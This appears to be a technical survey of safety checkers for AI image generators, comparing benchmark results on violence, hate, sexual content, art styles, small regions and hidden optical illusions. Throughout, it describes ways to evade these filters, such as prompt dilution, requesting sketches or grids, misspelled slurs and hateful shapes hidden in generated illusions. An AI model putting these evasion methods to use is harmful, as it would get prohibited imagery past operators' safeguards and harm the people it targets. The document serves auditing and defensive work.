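The Stable Diffusion checker covers none of the four columns because its stored concepts are all sexual. Even a very bloody picture of a stabbing is usually far from all of those concepts.

Rando and colleagues generated pictures of killings and gore, and the checker did not block them. It also passed violent pictures of children, because matching a "special care" concept only makes the checker stricter about sexual content.

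**Example – a stricter setting does not fill the gap**

Suppose a violent image has a similarity of 0.10 to the nearest stored concept, whose threshold is 0.19. To block the image, the operator would have to raise the adjustment from zero to more than 0.09. The checker would then also block every harmless image at least as similar to that concept, which could include many ordinary pictures of people.

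An operator could instead store an 18th embedding, computed from words that describe violence, and choose its threshold with labelled images.

### Scores for violence, hate and self-harm

Five of the eight classifiers in UnsafeBench covered violence and hate. The table gives their F1 scores on real-world and generated images combined, with sexual content for comparison.

| | Violence | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual content |
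|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.483 | None |
| MultiHeaded | 0.426 | 0.292 | None | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | 0.550 | 0.210 | 0.590 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.615 | 0.270 | 0.333 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4V | 0.738 | 0.423 | 0.590 | 0.847 |

The average F1 score is about 0.60 for violence, 0.50 for self-harm and 0.35 for hate. All five classifiers scored lower for hate on generated images than on real-world ones. Q16's score fell from 0.641 to 0.336 and GPT-4V's from 0.556 to 0.254. Part of the drop may come from a different share of hateful images in the two sets, since F1 depends on that share. For self-harm, all four classifiers that covered it scored higher on generated images.

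Small differences in this table mean little. The people who labelled UnsafeBench often disagreed, and Alecci and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some of its labels may be wrong.

F1 also does not show how much the two best classifiers for hate differ. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly blocked 16.6% of the permitted ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly blocked 42.5%.

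**Example – opposite errors on hate**

These error rates and F1 scores are consistent with a test in which about 16% of the images were hateful and the rest were permitted.

| | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful images blocked | 111 | 137 |
| Hateful images missed | 49 | 23 |
| Permitted images blocked | 139 | 357 |

Q16 has the higher F1 score, but GPT-4V misses fewer than half as many hateful images. An operator that sends every flagged image to a human reviewer might prefer GPT-4V, if it can handle the extra reviews. An operator that refuses flagged images automatically would probably find GPT-4V's 357 false alarms unacceptable. Both classifiers would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than on UnsafeBench's borderline images.

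Running both classifiers would miss some hateful images. Qu and colleagues found 58 that passed both. Some showed swastika tattoos, and others showed the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature common in memes.

### Violence and self-harm

Blood looks much the same in an operating theatre, a news photograph and a horror film. OpenAI illustrates its moderation service with a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The service correctly flags the frame as violent, but many operators would still allow it.

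Separate category ratings can help an operator apply its own rule. SafeSearch rates both violence and medical content, so an operator could send images that rate highly on both to a reviewer instead of blocking them. But these ratings depend on how an image looks. When Google Cloud demonstrated SafeSearch on a photograph of avocado toast, all the ratings were low, but medical content was rated highest, which Google attributed to the close-up view.

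A platform that moderates photographs can consider who published them, such as a hospital or a news agency. A newly generated image has no publisher, so its main context is the prompt. A user who wants gore can describe it as a surgical illustration, so a checker that trusted the prompt would be easy to evade.

Whether an injury is self-harm depends on who caused it and why, which a picture may not show. Scars can come from self-harm, an assault or surgery, and a very thin person may have an eating disorder or another illness. The term is also broad, and the examples behind UnsafeBench's search terms ranged from cutting to nail-biting and alcohol abuse. An operator should decide which of these behaviours it prohibits before comparing recall figures.

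### Hate symbols and memes

A swastika's meaning differs between a Nazi rally and a history lesson about that rally, and it is also a religious symbol in Hinduism, Buddhism and Jainism. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial service, includes swastikas in its Nazi category only in the clockwise form that the party used. The category also covers other Nazi symbols, Nazi uniforms and depictions of Hitler. Many Hindu swastikas also turn clockwise, so direction alone cannot distinguish Nazi from religious use.

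Hive states that this category does not cover the symbols of other white supremacist groups. An auditor should therefore list specific hate symbols and test each one. UnsafeBench's definition of hate includes the Celtic cross and the skull and crossbones among its examples. Most pictures of these symbols are harmless, and a checker that blocked every skull and crossbones would also block pictures of a child's pirate party.

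Small symbols are also harder to detect, such as a tattoo that fills only a tiny part of a picture. A generator can also produce an optical illusion containing a symbol that people recognise only from a distance.

Some hateful memes contain no hateful symbol. A photograph of an animal and the name of a religious group are each harmless, but a meme that captions the photograph with the name may be hateful. To detect this, a checker has to read the words, recognise the animal and work out what the combination implies. Meta published Hateful Memes, a set of 11,605 memes, to test this ability. Alecci and colleagues sent each meme to OpenAI's service as a single image without a transcript, which is also how an output checker would receive it. Supplying the words separately would skip the reading step and could overstate performance.

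### Offensive words inside images

Older generators drew words badly, but newer ones can put a readable slur on a sign or a T-shirt. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) introduced ToxicBench, a benchmark for this problem, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*. They asked five generators for images containing offensive words, then tested three ways of detecting such images.

Two of the methods were the MultiHeaded and Stable Diffusion checkers. The third used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from the images, then used the program Detoxify to rate how offensive the text was. The table gives the share of images each method detected.

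| Generator | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion checker | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |

Detoxify recognised every requested word as offensive in plain text, so the misses in the last column happened because the generator misspelled the word or the OCR software misread it. People can often recognise a slur with a wrong letter, but Detoxify may give it a low score. FLUX drew words most accurately, so its slurs were the easiest to detect. Some of the undetected SDXL images may not have contained a readable slur, so the 49.7% probably understates how well the method works on legible text.

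The Stable Diffusion checker has no category for offensive language, yet it detected 27% to 47% of the images containing it. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which links pictures with text. A checker may therefore catch some images in a category that a coverage table leaves blank, but an operator should not rely on these accidental detections.

Even with better OCR, a checker would need context to interpret the text in an image. The words "yellow fever" name a disease on a hospital poster, but beside a picture of Asian people they can be a sexual remark. A word list cannot distinguish the two uses. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* describes a tool that reads the text in an image and compares it with the customer's own list of prohibited words. Customers could add common misspellings to the list, but a misspelling of one word may be the correct spelling of another.

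Kumar and colleagues also tried to stop generators from drawing offensive words by adapting two existing methods, AURA and Safe-CLIP. They measured how much each method changed the text in the images, and found that both damaged harmless text almost as much as offensive text. On their scale, AURA changed offensive text by 2.56 and harmless text by 2.20, while Safe-CLIP changed them by 2.77 and 2.75. An operator whose users need posters and signs is better off using OCR in its output checker, provided it also tests the OCR on misspelled words.

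### Public figures and private people

Whether a picture of a real person is acceptable often depends on who the person is and whether they agreed to it. The picture may identify the person, but it does not show whether they agreed. The same picture of an actor holding a bottle could be a licensed advertisement or a false endorsement.

Rando and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion did not restrict realistic images of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time. UnsafeBench cannot measure this gap because none of its 11 categories is for a person's likeness.

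A service can search prompts for the names of public figures and check images with face recognition, which turns each face into an embedding and compares it with stored embeddings of known people. Google lists separate celebrity filters for prompts and finished images, and describes both as covering photorealistic pictures. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* lists celebrities and inappropriate content as separate things that Rekognition recognises, so an operator that uses only the moderation labels will not detect public figures.

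Both methods can block harmless requests. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a user reported that Google's Imagen generator had refused to draw a close-up of a man named John Smith in a suit. The user had chosen the setting that allows images of adults, which Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes as including celebrities. The error code matches the one Google lists for celebrities in prompts, so the name probably triggered the filter. This is only one user's report, but many private people share a name with someone famous.

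A correct match can also lead to the wrong decision. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost described a video service that had a signed licence to use an artist's likeness. Google's system rejected the artist's photograph before generation began. The filter could not check the licence, which existed only as a paper document.

Operators can solve this by attaching permission to a customer's account. Google Cloud does something similar in its video generator, Veo, which rejects pictures of children unless the customer's project is on an approved list. For a licensed likeness, the operator would check the contract once and then let that account generate images of that person. The permission should name the person and the permitted uses, since a licence for advertisements is unlikely to cover nudity.

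Private individuals are harder to protect because no service has a list of their faces. Building one would require collecting face data from millions of people, many of whom would object. Even a complete list would work poorly, because the chance of a false match grows with the number of faces on it.

**Example – matching faces against a long list**

Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Comparing a newly generated face with 10,000 public figures then has about a 1% chance of producing a false match, while comparing it with 10 million private people is almost certain to produce at least one.

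A checker that blocks all sexual images also blocks those of real people, famous or not, without the service having to identify them. This protects people from some of the most serious abuse, which is also illegal in many places. It doesn't stop a user from making a fake photograph of a neighbour being arrested.

To depict a private person accurately, a user generally has to upload a photograph. The service can then ask for proof of consent or refuse to edit photographs of faces. Google also lets customers exclude people from generated images, which would suit a furniture catalogue but not pictures of a crowded beach. Where none of these measures applies, the person depicted may have to complain after the image has spread. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* mentions a form for reporting suspected abuse, and any operator that allows realistic images of people should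 have one.

### Journalism, art and education

Checkers that cover more categories may also refuse more legitimate images. One that blocks violence may refuse an illustration for an article about a war, one that blocks Nazi symbols may refuse a picture for a history lesson, and one that blocks real people may refuse satire of politicians. GPT-4V's 42.5% false positive rate on hate shows that such errors occur in practice.

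But an operator can detect a category without blocking it. OpenAI advises customers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions. An operator can block one category, send another to a reviewer and only record a third. It can also set different rules for different customers, or write exceptions into the instructions for a vision-language model. An operator whose checker has no hate category can do none of this for hateful images.

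**Example – reviewing instead of refusing**

An educational service generates 20,000 images a day, of which 20 are hateful. Its hate checker has 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 16 hateful images and about 100 permitted ones. Refusing every flagged image would block about 100 legitimate requests a day. If a reviewer took one minute per image, checking all 116 would take about two hours.

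A service that generates a million images a day would need about 50 times as much reviewing for each category, so it could not handle every category this way. It could reserve review for customers with a clear need, such as schools and publishers, and refuse flagged images for everyone else. That would be unfair to independent artists, who should at least be able to appeal.

The case for exceptions is stronger for teaching and art than for journalism. A generated picture does not record an event, so journalism usually loses little when a generator blocks a realistic image of a massacre. Teachers and artists lose more because they often want a picture of something that nobody photographed. An operator can measure how often it blocks such legitimate images by adding illustrations for history lessons, medical diagrams, war paintings and political cartoons to its test set of permitted images,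 and reporting a separate false positive rate for each category.

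## Paintings, drawings and other non-photographic styles

A user can ask a generator for an oil painting or a cartoon as easily as for a photograph. Many checkers were trained on photographs, so they may block a scene in one style and pass it in another. A user needs no technical skill or access to the checker to exploit this weakness, and many people who ask for a painting are not trying to evade anything.

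The problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it later classifies. A detector trained on photographs of naked people learns whatever features separate them from its other training images, including body shape, skin texture, lighting and colour. A line drawing keeps the body shape but loses most of the other features.

### What detectors look at

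In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three detectors for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images on harmless pictures, mostly of people. They then mapped which parts of the wrongly flagged pictures influenced the result. For two detectors, they did this by hiding random regions and recording how the prediction changed.

All three detectors reacted to women's faces, and exposed skin also seemed to matter. LAION's detector relied mainly on faces. In one picture it focused on a woman's face, although the man beside her was much more exposed. On one of the two sets of photographs, LAION's detector flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of the images of men. The Stable Diffusion checker also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, so shape influences it too.

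A detector that depends on realistic faces and skin will probably do worse on a drawing with flat colours and a simplified face. Leu and colleagues did not test drawings, but their third detector could also miss them for another reason. It gives each image a score for five classes: porn, hentai (sexually explicit anime), sexy, neutral and drawings. The usual rule blocks an image only if its porn score is above 0.7, so a sexually explicit drawing could get through if it scores high for hentai or drawings instead.

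**Example – a rule that ignores drawings**

Suppose an explicit anime picture scores 0.85 for hentai, 0.08 for porn, 0.04 for drawings, 0.02 for sexy and 0.01 for neutral. The detector has classified the picture correctly, but the rule passes it because its porn score is below 0.7. If the five scores always add up to one, the rule can never block a picture that scores above 0.3 for hentai.

*DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts and generated images, avoids this by adding the probabilities for hentai, sexual and porn, which would give the example picture a score of 0.95. Discourse, which makes forum software, lets administrators set separate thresholds for drawings, hentai, porn and sexy images. An operator should check which scores its rule uses before concluding that the detector cannot recognise drawings.

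### Real and generated images compared

UnsafeBench allows a broader comparison because it contains both real-world and generated images. The table shows the F1 scores that Qu and colleagues measured for sexual content.

| Classifier | Real-world images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
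| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

The most informative comparison is between LAION's detector and MultiHeaded. Both build on CLIP, but LAION's detector did better on real-world images and MultiHeaded did better on generated ones, which in each case was the kind of image it was trained on. MultiHeaded was trained on only 800 images, while Leu and colleagues put LAION's training set at about 242,000, so the kind of training image seems to have mattered more than the number.

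Training data explains the other results less well. The Stable Diffusion checker had the largest fall, although it was not trained on labelled photographs. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are general-purpose models, yet one improved and the other got worse. Q16 was trained on real-world images, and its F1 score for violence fell from 0.693 to 0.612 on generated ones, but its score for shocking images rose from 0.630 to 0.836.

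The table also does not isolate the effect of style, because the generated images were noisier and more complex than the real-world ones. Most of the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, so newer generators may give different results. Across all categories, 44% of the generated images and 36% of the real-world ones were unsafe, and this share affects F1.

Qu and colleagues collected the sexual images that the first three classifiers in the table had misjudged, sorted them into four groups by CLIP embedding, and looked at the image nearest the centre of each group. Among the generated images that the classifiers had missed, two groups showed nudity in an artistic style and the other two consisted of grids of small pictures. The classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity in real-world images. Artistic fight scenes and grids also appeared among the violent images that Q16 and GPT-4V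 had missed.

### The style and grid experiment

Four central images cannot prove that style causes misses, so Qu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment:

1. They chose 40 realistic unsafe images from LAION-5B, 20 sexual and 20 violent. LAION's detector and NudeNet had correctly flagged the sexual ones, and Q16 had correctly flagged the violent ones.
2. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each image as an oil painting at six strengths, from 0.1 to 0.6.
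3. They also made three grid versions of each image, with 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 panels.
4. They inspected the results and removed those in which the content had changed. This left 17 original images and 153 variations, or nine for each original.
5. They ran the three detectors on what remained.

The share of correct answers generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger and as the number of panels rose. Grids add a separate difficulty because each panel gets fewer pixels. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of LAION-5B with Lexica because it changed the style or layout while keeping the content the same.

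The sample is very small. Even if a detector had judged all 17 originals, one different answer at a given strength would have moved its score by about 6 percentage points. The researchers lost 23 of their 40 originals, and images whose content survives repainting may not be typical.

Another problem is that the detectors had already classified every original correctly, so their accuracy could only stay the same or fall. Some of those correct answers were probably close calls that almost any edit would have reversed. A comparison with photographic versions that Stable Diffusion had edited to the same degree would have shown how much of the fall was due to style. Testing MultiHeaded on the same images would have shown whether a checker trained on generated images is more accurate.

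The experiment therefore supports the view that painting effects and grids cause misses, but it can't be used to estimate how many to expect on a live service. It also tested only one style, oil painting, which keeps much of the colour and shading that a pencil sketch removes.

### Newer models on cartoons and sketches

*Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on photographs, cartoons and sketches. There were 400 photographs of naked people and 400 harmless ones, 400 pornographic cartoons and 500 harmless ones, and 500 pornographic sketches and 500 harmless ones. The table gives recall.

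| Model | Photographs | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% | 100.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90.8% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 95.8% | 98.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 83.3% | 97.3% | 79.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 67.0% | 93.0% | 67.4% |

No model wrongly flagged more than 5.2% of the harmless images in any style. All seven models had their highest recall on cartoons, but this doesn't show whether drawings are harder to classify than photographs, because the sets differ in content as well as style. The photographs show nudity in places such as forests and supermarkets, and the person sometimes fills little of the frame. The prohibited cartoons are pornographic, so they are probably more explicit and easier to recognise.

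Cartoons and sketches make a fairer comparison because the prohibited images in both sets are pornographic. Every model caught a smaller share of the sketches, with drops of about 5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 18 for Llama 3.2 Vision and 26 for OpenAI's moderation service. This fits the explanation that detectors have fewer useful cues in sketches, which usually lack colour and shading. However, the two sets also show different scenes, which could affect the results.

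Developers have since replaced several of these models, so an operator should repeat the test on its current checker. A vendor's own benchmark may not cover non-photographic styles. Imagga compared its adult-content model with those of Amazon, Google and Clarifai, but left cartoons and drawings out of the test. The company says its model responds well to synthetic images that look sufficiently real, but a buyer can infer little from that about how the model handles anime.

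Neither AlDahoul and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues scored anime or 3D renders separately. Realistic renders keep the lighting and skin texture of a photograph, so a checker should miss them less often than sketches, but operators whose users often ask for renders need to measure this.

### When a painted nude is permitted

Passing a painted nude is an error for a checker only if the operator prohibits painted nudes. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. For UnsafeBench, they judged images by content and intention, regardless of style. An operator that allows artistic nudity would therefore consider some of a checker's misses on UnsafeBench to be correct decisions.

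By contrast, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) counted all artistic nudity as safe. The study tested three detectors: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (based on Yahoo's model) and the dating app Bumble's Private Detector. An artists' rights group, Don't Delete Art, supplied 143 contemporary works that platforms such as Instagram and Facebook had removed between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that the detectors flagged.

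| Detector | Removed artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector blocked the least art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues concluded that it was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at recognising art.

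NudeNet's 8.0% is a low false positive rate for an operator that permits classical nudes. If the operator prohibits nudity in every medium, it means NudeNet misses 92% of these images.

The detectors flagged the removed artworks more often than the WikiArt nudes. About two-thirds of the removed works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so the cues that detectors learn from photographs may explain part of the difference. The removed works may also have been more explicit, since a platform had already objected to them.

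Detection rates also varied by painter. All three detectors flagged 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, who painted fairly realistic nudes, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are simplified and elongated. NudeNet and Private Detector also flagged paintings of women significantly more often than paintings of men (8.3% versus 5.5% for NudeNet).

### Teaching a detector to recognise art

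Riccio and colleagues retrained all three detectors on WikiArt nudes, labelled safe, and pornography from Reddit, labelled unsafe. The retrained detectors correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources, but each passed only about 60% of the removed artworks. The pass rates of NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 on these artworks changed little with retraining, while Private Detector's fell from 78.5% to 57.9%.

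The researchers concluded that the image alone may not contain enough information to distinguish contemporary art from pornography. The detectors may also have failed because they learned to tell paintings from photographs, which would work on the training sources but not on photographic art. Such a detector would also pass a pornographic painting. Operators that retrain a checker on permitted art should therefore include prohibited images in the same styles.

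Riccio and colleagues also tried CLIP without retraining it. They wrote five phrases for pornography and five for artistic nudity, then classified each image by how closely it matched them. This method passed 84.7% of the removed artworks and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, but it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, compared with 95.8% for NudeNet. Most of the pornographic images it missed showed women in refined poses and lighting. A checker that counts an artistic appearance in an image's favor will probably pass some prohibited images that look artistic, which an attacker could exploit.

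Operators can also use a classifier that gives graded results. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used one that rates NSFW content as neutral, low, medium or high. The paper counted everything except neutral as NSFW, but an operator could permit low-rated paintings and send medium-rated ones to a reviewer.

### Testing each style separately

An auditor can measure the effect of style with matched sets, which show the same content in several styles:

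1. Write down what the policy permits in each style. It might allow nudity in paintings but prohibit sexual acts in every medium.
2. Choose prohibited and permitted images from the labelled test set, leaving out anything that is illegal to hold. Include images that the checker currently gets wrong, so that its scores can rise as well as fall.
3. Make a version of each image in every style that users often request, such as oil painting, pencil sketch, anime and 3D render. Add a version that the same software has edited but kept photographic.
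4. Ask people to confirm that the content has not changed, and label each version against the policy for its style. If one version has changed, drop the whole set.
5. Run the checker at its normal threshold and report recall and false positive rate for each style.
6. Add art that the policy permits, such as museum nudes, life drawings and contemporary photography, and report its false positive rate separately.

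Matched sets also let the auditor compare results image by image, which gives a clearer answer than comparing two unrelated samples.

**Example – 200 scenes in two styles**

A checker blocks 180 of 200 prohibited scenes as photographs and 150 as sketches, so its recall falls from 90% to 75%. It blocks 36 scenes only as photographs and 6 only as sketches. If style made no difference, those 42 scenes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would occur about 3 times in a million.

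Average recall across styles can hide a serious weakness in one of them. If 90% of the prohibited images in a test are photographs, with 95% recall, and 10% are sketches, with 50% recall, overall recall is 90.5%. A user who discovers that sketches get through will ask only for sketches, and the checker will miss half of them. The operator should therefore set a minimum recall for every style it offers, and could switch off or review any style that falls below it.

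## Small regions, shrunken images and multi-panel layouts

A checker can miss prohibited content that fills only a small part of an image, such as a poster on the wall of a crowded room or one panel of a comic, even when the image is in a familiar style. Many checkers shrink an image before classifying it, which removes detail. Those built on CLIP then summarise the whole image in a single embedding, where the rest of the image can outweigh the prohibited part.

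### What resizing removes

CLIP models usually take 224 × 224 pixel images. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel image to that size divides every length by about 4.6, so a region 100 pixels wide becomes about 22 pixels wide and loses 95% of its pixels. The table shows the effect of the same reduction on images with several panels.

| Part of the image | Width at 1,024 pixels | Width at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
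| Small region | 100 | 22 |
| Panel of a 2 × 2 grid | 512 | 112 |
| Panel of a 3 × 3 grid | 341 | 75 |
| Panel of a 4 × 4 grid | 256 | 56 |

If each panel of a 3 × 3 grid contains a complete scene, a face that takes up a tenth of the scene's width shrinks to 7 or 8 pixels wide. This fits the UnsafeBench experiment, in which accuracy generally fell as the number of panels rose.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *DetailCLIP*, measured how object size affects CLIP by searching a photo collection for objects by name. The score for the top search result (Recall@1) was 8.63% with no limit on object size, 5.75% on images whose largest object filled at most 10% of the area, and 3.98% when the limit was 1%. A 100 × 100-pixel region fills just under 1% of a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image. The sets of images may have differed in other ways, so these figures show a trend but can't predict a checker's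 miss rate.

Wide and tall pictures can lose whole regions. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the standard preparation for OpenCLIP, an openly published family of CLIP models, shrinks a picture's shorter side to 224 pixels and then keeps only the central square.

**Example – a wide picture**

If a service generates a picture 1,792 pixels wide and 1,024 high, then shrinks it to 392 × 224 pixels and passes only the middle 224 columns to the checker, the checker never receives the other 43% of the picture. No threshold can make it block something there.

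Operators should look for such a crop in the code that prepares images. If they find one, they could add plain borders to make the picture square, although this shrinks the content further, or run the checker on two overlapping squares, one from each end.

### Objects away from the centre

CLIP models recognise objects less reliably near the edge of an image, even when the image isn't cropped. Chew and colleagues took 418 photographs that each showed an object and a piece of furniture, and tested 17 models on choosing the correct description of each from four options. All 17 did worse when the object was off-centre. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP was correct for 94.2% of the photographs when the object was near the centre and 76.7% when it was off-centre.

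Position may not explain the whole gap, since these photographs also varied in object size and context. When the researchers pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, the same model scored 30.5% on pictures at the centre and 26.0% on those near the edge.

The model divides an image into patches, computes an embedding for each, and combines information from them into a summary embedding. An object can be represented in the patch embeddings but largely missing from the summary. In one pair of photographs, the concept "dog" dropped out of the summary when the dog was off-centre. In another photograph, the patch embeddings still carried information about a bottle and a socket that was largely missing from the summary. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) similarly found that secondary objects could be identified much better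 from the embeddings of their own regions than from the summary.

Chew and colleagues tried two repairs that need no retraining. One makes the summary draw more heavily on the patches. It raised the off-centre accuracy of OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32 model from 31.9% to 49.2%, but that of ViT-L/14 only from 76.7% to 77.3%. The other draws red boxes around objects found by a separate detector. This helped several models a great deal, but it left ViT-L/14's off-centre accuracy unchanged and lowered its centre accuracy from 94.2% to 87.6%. An operator therefore needs to test either repair on the exact model its checker uses.

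### How a crowded scene dilutes a concept

A toy model shows why extra content matters even when every object is large enough to recognise. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine similarity of 1 to the concept "dog", and k unrelated objects, such as a bicycle or a tree, are then added. Each one adds a component to the embedding that is equal in length to the dog's component and perpendicular to all the others.

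The combined embedding has length √(1 + k). Scaling it back to length one shrinks the dog's part by the same factor, so:

cosine similarity to "dog" = 1/√(1 + k)

| Unrelated contents (k) | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.32 |

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for this model. It shows that, under idealised conditions, the embedding of an image with two objects is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length one. It also reports that in photographs from COCO, a labelled image collection, the average similarity between a photograph and the name of each object in it fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the names matched the photographs about as closely as they matched random noise.

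Objects in real images do not contribute equally to the embedding. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP had trouble locating a person in pictures dominated by a plane or bus. In the toy model, a dog that contributes half as much as the only other object has a similarity of 0.45, the same as a dog that contributes equally with four other objects.

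Dilution does not remove all the information, however. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings. Their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, still well above chance. A checker with a trained head may therefore detect some details that a comparison with a stored concept would miss.

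A user can exploit the effect by requesting unrelated details along with prohibited content. Rando and colleagues named this technique prompt dilution. It needs only black-box access, without knowledge of the stored concepts. In one of their examples, explicit images got past the Stable Diffusion checker about half the time, but they tried only a few requests, so this is not a general miss rate.

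**Example – a dog filter**

A checker blocks pictures whose similarity to "dog" is above 0.19. A picture of a dog alone has a similarity of 0.25, so the checker blocks it. If the toy model's proportions hold, adding one unrelated object lowers the similarity to 0.18 and adding four lowers it to 0.11, so the checker passes both pictures.

A threshold of 0.10 would catch both, but probably with many more false alarms. Rando and colleagues suggested, but did not test, dividing an image into its components and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

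### Shapes hidden across a whole scene

A checker can also miss a shape that fills the entire picture. In some generated optical illusions, ordinary parts of a scene, such as buildings and trees, together form a word or symbol that people often notice only when they step back or squint.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested checkers on illusions containing hateful messages. They used Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an added network that makes a generated scene follow the shapes in a second image. Combining 62 images of hateful words and symbols with 30 harmless scenes gave 1,860 pictures. Three labellers, deciding by majority vote, found a complete message in 1,571 of them. They noticed 1,031 of these messages immediately and the other 540 only after steps such as blurring or shrinking the picture.

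The Stable Diffusion checker blocked 3.0% of all 1,860 images. The table shows how often it and some of the other models flagged the 1,571 illusions, and how often they flagged the original messages in plain view.

| Model | Plain words | Hidden words | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
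| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 2.3% | 100.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

These figures, which Qu and colleagues call accuracy, are recall, because every image in the test was hateful. Q16 scored highest of six classifiers, at 0.245. LLaVA-Next scored highest of nine vision-language models, at 0.102, after the researchers gave it step-by-step instructions for finding hidden patterns.

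The plain messages help show whether a checker missed a hidden message because it was hidden or because the checker does not cover that kind of content. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged most of the plain words and hardly any of the hidden ones, even though it has no hate category. GPT-4o flagged every plain message, so it could recognise the content. The differences are too large for the small sample of 23 plain words and 39 plain symbols to explain.

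The vision-language models also failed on harmless illusions, a problem that a clearer policy on hate would not fix. When the researchers hid digits in 260 pictures and asked what the hidden pattern was, the best model answered correctly for only 9.5% of the pictures.

### Why the vision encoders miss hidden shapes

Qu and colleagues trace the failures to the models' image encoders. Every openly published model they tested used a vision transformer, the patch-based design described above, and many used the one from CLIP.

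CLIP grouped the illusions by scene, regardless of the message hidden in them. The embeddings were also closer to descriptions of the scene than to the hidden words. CLIP's attention maps highlighted the right places for visible objects such as a truck, but not for the hidden symbol.

The researchers suggest three reasons: CLIP's training data contained few such illusions, its training captions mostly describe obvious objects, and it cannot take a second look at an image and see it differently, as a person can. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately and could not examine the encoders inside the commercial services.

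Their training experiments support the broader claim about encoders. They trained a classifier on CLIP's existing embeddings of hateful illusions and a similar number of harmless ones. It classified 62.2% of the test images correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Retraining CLIP as well raised this to 82.3%, and adding learned prompts like those in Q16 raised it to 93.8%. They don't report whether the test images contained new messages, so the best classifier may partly have learned the 62 messages in the set.

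### Blurring and shrinking an image to reveal a shape

Removing detail can help a checker find a hidden shape. Qu and colleagues tried several changes to the images and got the largest gain from blurring them and then applying histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast. Q16's recall rose from 0.21 to 0.82 and GPT-4o's from 0.03 to 0.70.

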